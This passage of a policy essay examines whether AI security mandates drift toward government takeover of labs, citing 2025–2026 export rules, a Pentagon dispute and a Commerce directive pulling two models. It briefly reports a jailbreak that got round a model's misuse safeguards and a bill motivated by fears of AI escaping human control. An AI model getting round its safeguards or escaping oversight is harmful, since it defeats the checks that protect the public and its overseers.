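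Industry has objected to security rules more directly. In January 2025, Oracle executive Ken Glueck called the diffusion rule "wildly overbroad" and among the most destructive rules ever to hit American technology (Glueck, 2025, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*). Oracle had a lot to lose because it sells computing power around the world. Glueck objected to the rule's breadth and the damage to business, which is a reason to write a narrow rule but doesn't show that a narrow rule would expand.

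The labs may be doing more to invite nationalization than any security rule does. An executive who compares AI to nuclear weapons supplies the main premise of Smith's argument that no state will leave such a technology in private hands. Thierer notes that calls for nationalization returned in 2026 after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. Labs should not keep quiet about real dangers, but a lab that compares AI to nuclear weapons should expect officials to take the comparison seriously.

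### Industries that already have security mandates

If security mandates tended to turn into state control, it should have happened in other dangerous industries. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared American security regimes for industries including nuclear plants, the power grid, chemical plants, defense contractors, health records and payment cards. Private companies operate in all of these fields under security rules, several of which are mandatory. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear plant operators and requires safeguards against sabotage, but the operators still sell the electricity. Defense contractors must protect classified information and report to a government agency on how they do it.

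The contractors' example is weaker than it looks, because a company can avoid those rules by giving up government contracts. A lab under a mandate would have to comply whether or not it worked for the government. Nuclear plants and the electric grid are closer comparisons.

The study found that regulators often did too little. The health department's staff for investigating breaches of medical privacy shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose. The Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in over a decade. A federal program approved cloud services so slowly that some agencies used unapproved ones. In 2023 the legal authority for the chemical program expired, even though more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of the plants it covered. Security rules don't always lead to more rules,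 and Congress can let them lapse. An AI mandate might have more powerful supporters, though, because intelligence agencies would have a stake in keeping it.

These cases are a poor test of the takeover argument. Mitch and colleagues wanted to know how to make companies comply, so they chose regimes that apply to organizations outside the government. That choice excluded any industry the state had taken over.

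Nuclear materials are the obvious missing case. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the plants that produced it in quantity. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under license, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. This history supports Smith by showing that Congress will ban private ownership of something it regards as the makings of a bomb. But it is poor evidence for nationalization by stealth, because Congress created the monopoly openly in a single law, before there was a private nuclear industry to take over, and loosened it within eight years. AI labs, by contrast, already have many shareholders and customers who would fight a takeover.

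### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues outline four ways to improve security at the labs. Their ratings are judgments because they found too little public data to determine which existing regimes produce the best security.

| Option | Who has to comply | Security expected | Burden on labs | Penalty for falling short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Fines, public disclosure, suspension of operations |
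| Authorization for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Loss of authorization |
| Industry-led certification | Developers that join | Medium to low | Low | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure |
| Voluntary collaboration | Nobody | Low | Low | None |

Only the first option is a security mandate in the sense used here. Under it, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department to review each lab's security plan, inspect its sites and test its systems by attacking them. The institute could also suspend a lab. Labs would still make the main decisions if the institute could use this power only against a lab that had failed a published standard.

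That depends partly on how the standard is written. Some regimes prescribe exact measures, such as how to encrypt data, and leave little to interpretation. Others set an outcome and let the company choose how to reach it, as the chemical program did with its 18 performance standards. RAND's proposal combines the two approaches. Companies have good reasons to like flexible standards, but an official who must judge whether a plan is good enough can more easily use that decision to bargain over unrelated matters. Companies that fear a takeover should probably prefer exact rules, even though these go out of date faster.

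The fourth option is government help that labs could decline. This avoids the veto, but RAND expects it to provide the least security, and a lab that skimped on security would face no penalty.

### A limited mandate as a substitute for takeover

Some people who fear a takeover should perhaps want a security mandate soon. Labs that protect their weights adequately are less likely to suffer a theft that panics officials in Washington. If something still goes wrong, officials can tighten an existing law and will be less tempted to seize the labs. In a comment under *Soft Nationalization*, one of its authors expects government involvement to grow over two to five years, and thinks that whether this leads to total nationalization will probably depend on how well milder measures work.

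The history of the power grid fits this idea. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, the industry set up a body to write voluntary reliability standards, which some companies didn't fully follow. A larger blackout came in 2003, and Congress responded in 2005 by giving that body the power to penalize companies, which the body had asked for. The utilities kept running the grid. But a blackout doesn't give a rival a weapon, as stolen model weights could, so officials had less reason to go further.

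Some of Ball's arguments also point toward acting early, though he doesn't draw this conclusion about weight security. *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) imagines an America with a large drug industry and no agency to approve medicines, until a company issues a warning. In an interview with Cognitive Revolution the same month, Ball described about 20 people in the administration "improvising an AI governance regime from scratch", most of them with little background in AI, and said he wanted Congress involved. A security law that Congress had debated in public would leave less to improvise. But Ball also told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", which is a reason to wait until the public demands something.

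A security mandate can substitute for a takeover only if the takeover is meant to stop theft. It doesn't address Smith's worry, and it wouldn't have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was about how the military could use the model. A commenter on the Convergence essay argues that if the government were frightened enough of superintelligence, it would get around the legal and economic obstacles, and the result would look like full nationalization whatever it was called.

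A mandate could also make an emergency takeover easier to carry out. The government would already have inspectors who know the buildings, a register of the most capable models and perhaps a list of key people. It is unclear how much this would matter, because the state already has strong powers. Ball accepts that the government could in principle commandeer computing power under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president put defense needs ahead of other orders. He thinks it won't, because the state and the labs depend on each other and because banks, universities and other industries that rely on AI would resist.

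A mandate that failed would hurt the substitution argument most. If Congress required SL5, the labs passed their audits, and China stole the weights anyway, officials would have evidence that private companies can't protect AI even when the law compels them to. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on that claim. If Congress instead required SL3 and acknowledged that it wouldn't stop a determined state, the law would be easier to defend after such a theft but would do less to prevent one.

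## What security powers have led to in the United States since 2025

As of early December 2026, Congress has required neither SL3 nor SL5, and no federal law requires every frontier lab to protect its weights to a stated standard. We therefore can't yet observe how a security mandate affects the labs. But officials have used or threatened to use other security powers against AI companies, and politicians have proposed public ownership for reasons that have little to do with security. These cases partially test whether mandatory security leads to government takeover.

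### The law on weight security today

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to a mandate. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they prevent theft of unreleased weights. If they break their own published rules, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each company chooses its level of protection, so a lab that promised SL2 and delivered it would comply.

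In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write physical security and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, including model weights, and to put them into its contracts. These requirements don't apply to labs that sell nothing to the Pentagon.

On paper, the diffusion rule that Ball attacked in January 2025 went further than either. It added model weights to the Commerce Department's list of controlled exports, as entry 4E091. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the entry covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials would normally refuse a license to send such weights abroad. The rule limited where a company could send its own weights, but it didn't require a lab to guard weights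 kept in the United States.

Some legal commentators date the rescission of the diffusion rule to May 2025, or even to the start of Trump's term. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's auditor, gives a more exact account. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as if it were gone. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls, formally ended the rule on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been enforced".

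This history is some evidence against the idea that security rules only grow. However, the regulation that deleted the weights entry also tightened the controls on chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Many chip shipments to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, also need a license. The firm describes the chip controls as expanding since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". One reason the chip controls grew while the weights rule was deleted may be that buyers kept using the gaps in the chip rules that Ball described, whereas nobody ever had to evade the weights rule.

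### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to label it a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. Hegseth chose the label. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

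Congress wrote the supply chain power so that the Pentagon could exclude equipment that an adversary might sabotage. Hegseth used it against Anthropic, an American company, in a dispute over contract terms. The dispute did not involve the security of Anthropic's model weights.

The state took over none of the five decisions. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, which may be one reason the government didn't go further, since a buyer with a second supplier has less need to seize the first. A federal judge in California blocked the designation in late March, but an appeals court in Washington let a parallel designation under another law stand while it considered the case. Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in mid-June, when Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the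 government's attempt "legally dubious".

### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

The order that Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), looks much gentler. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

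The state takes over no decision if the developer is free to decline. The order's statement of policy addresses theft by promising to protect American intellectual property from adversaries, but none of the order's provisions requires a lab to secure its weights. Its security conditions apply to the government's access, so they protect the developer's model while officials are testing it.

Section 3(c) of the order bars reading "this section" as authority for mandatory licensing of new models. It leaves every other law unchanged, including the export laws, which the Commerce Department used ten days later to impose a license requirement on two models.

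### The export directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On the afternoon of June 12 Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the passage reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the company needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or provide it to any foreign person anywhere. This requirement covered some of Anthropic's own employees, as well as foreign citizens living in the United States who were not permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models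 off for everyone.

#### What the government was afraid of

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as a narrow trick that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbroken Fable had shown how to exploit one flaw, and that every other model it tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, though it also wrote that Commerce Department testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

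The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, but both were talking about what a customer could get the model to do. Neither suggested that anyone had stolen the weights or was about to. Lutnick's letter did raise a fear of foreign spies. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, names China and Russia among the countries whose military intelligence services might use the models. A spy could use them through an ordinary account, however well Anthropic guarded the weights.

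#### The legal basis

Sources disagree about which law the directive rested on, partly over the role of 4E091, the entry for weights. Rozenshtein wrote before the letter became public and had to infer the basis. The law firm Mayer Brown's later *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds two grounds in the letter, neither of them 4E091. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials tell a company it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the same two.

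In June, 4E091, the export control entry for model weights, was still in the regulations, so the Commerce Department could have cited it. But the department had told its staff not to enforce the rule, and the entry would have been of little use against customers, who never receive the weights.

Both of the grounds Commerce chose required a very broad reading of the law. The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. The directive also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

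One argument would connect the directive to theft. Customers can train an imitation on a model's answers (a process called distillation), so Commerce could claim that letting foreigners use Fable amounts to handing over its technology. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would work in court. The regulations don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a programmer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Accepting the distillation argument would also erase the line between guarding weights and controlling customers, because every customer would become a possible thief. Drafters who want a narrow weight-security law should explicitly rule out treating use of a model as a transfer of its technology.

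#### How much control moved

The state gained control of two of the five decisions at once, who may use the models and when Anthropic could release them. The license requirement for foreign employees also gave officials a say over who could work with the models, which is part of the decision about hiring. If that counts as a full third decision, the threshold for a takeover was met from June 12 until June 26, when Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5. "Takeover" seems too strong a description, because Anthropic could still hire anyone and assign them to other work, and customers kept their access to all its older models. Still, one letter came surprisingly close to the threshold, without notice and, as far as the public knows, without a published test that the company had failed.

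Lutnick's letter of June 26 also let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable returned the next day.

The government gave up its formal power after 18 days but kept some influence. Anthropic promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests. It also promised computing power for government research and an advance look at its reports on misuse. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic calls the future industry standard voluntary. But after June 30, it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners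 could have Mythos 5.

OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request, without a directive. It first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Spencer Fane (2026), another law firm, argues that directives backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary system "coercive in practice". The timing supports this, since OpenAI announced its limited release two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off its best models. But OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step toward wider release, and it might have accepted a few weeks' delay for reasons other than fear of a directive.

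#### Who objected

The directive quickly met resistance. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the evidence behind it, the criteria for lifting the control and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, said at a July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). A software company with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the directive, but the government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had settled whether using a model counts as an export. Commerce could therefore claim again that it does.

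### The White House Accord

The newest arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a set of voluntary commitments with no legal force that Trump and several AI companies signed on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know what the auditors should check.

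Of the steps the government took in 2026, the accord most resembles the audited standard that Larkfield faced in the first section, except that a company can leave it without breaking the law. It moves none of the five decisions to the government, so there is nothing yet to reverse. Its deadlines concern safety and internal controls in general, not theft in particular. If the January standards cover weights, the accord could become a model for a mandate. The events of June give companies a reason to take part that has little to do with the accord's text, because an official who can stop a release under export law doesn't need the accord to include penalties.

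### Public ownership for other reasons

Proposals for public ownership mostly have financial motives. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, largely by converting promised grants into shares. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it gained a claim on Intel's profits but very little control. By 2026 people in Washington were discussing similar stakes in AI companies, the idea that Thierer attacked in the R Street essay. Senator Sanders's 50 percent plan would go much further, but it also aims to share the wealth from AI.

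Schneier on Security's case for nationalization is also economic. Security might become a concern once a lab had failed, since a bankrupt lab can't pay its guards and its creditors might want to sell the weights. But the government would still be acting because of the bankruptcy.

One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, does link government ownership to the dangers of AI. Introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, it would set up a compulsory testing program in the Department of Energy and fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without taking part. The department would also have to give Congress options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The sponsors are mainly worried about AI escaping human control or becoming a weapon. The bill would only require a study of nationalization,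 but it shows that members of Congress can take up the subject without first passing a security mandate.

### Whether a mandate would have made a difference

State control arrived in June 2026 without a weight-security mandate, which is strong evidence against the version of the takeover argument that says control depends on one. Opponents of state control who focus on blocking such a mandate would not have prevented anything that has happened so far.

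A mandate could still do harm. In February and June, officials used a security power for a purpose other than the one Congress or an agency had written it for, both times against the same company. This supports the fear behind the stealth argument. A mandate that let an official shut down a lab for "inadequate" protection could be misused in the same way, and Commerce has shown that it will act before explaining its reasons.

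This evidence is limited because both cases involved Anthropic, which was already on bad terms with the administration. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The cases may partly reflect a quarrel with one company rather than a tendency of security law, though the request to OpenAI suggests that the quarrel wasn't the only cause.

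A new power also matters less when officials already have broad ones. After June, a weight-security law would add little to what Commerce can threaten, at least until a court rejects the department's reading of export law. The law could still matter, because officials could use it without attracting as much attention. Switching off Fable angered customers around the world and worried allies, which probably helped get the decision reversed within three weeks. If an inspector delayed approval of a data center or turned down a researcher, hardly anyone outside the lab would notice, and officials would face much less pressure to back down.

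Anthropic and Rozenshtein both responded to the directive by calling for a law with clear standards and a defined process for blocking dangerous releases. A weight-security law could likewise specify exactly what a lab must do to pass. But such a law might do little to restrain officials. Section 3(c) of the June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, and Commerce imposed it anyway under a different law. If Congress wants a security mandate to limit state control as well as theft, it will also have to specify what the export and procurement laws do not allow.
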